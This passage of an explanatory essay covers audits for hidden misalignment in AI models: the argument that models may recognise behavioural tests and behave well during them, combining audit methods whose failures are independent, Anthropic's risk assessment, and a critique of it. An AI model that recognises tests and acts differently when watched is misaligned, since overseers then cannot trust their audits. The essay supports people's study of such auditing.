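Nanda does not think behavioural testing can provide high reliability either, since a capable model might recognise the tests and behave well during them. He recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Two audits that each miss half of all hidden goals would together miss a quarter if their failures were independent, but half if they missed the same goals. A dictionary and a behavioural test may share fewer gaps than two dictionaries trained on the same layer and data, which probably share many.

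Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across most situations is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the models were trained, and the alignment assessment. The argument does not require a complete account of the models' activations. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

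In November, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agreed but objected that such ratings depend on overall impressions of the evidence. Reporting how much of a decision passes through error nodes, and how often each tool finds deliberately hidden goals, would help readers judge how much to trust a clean audit.
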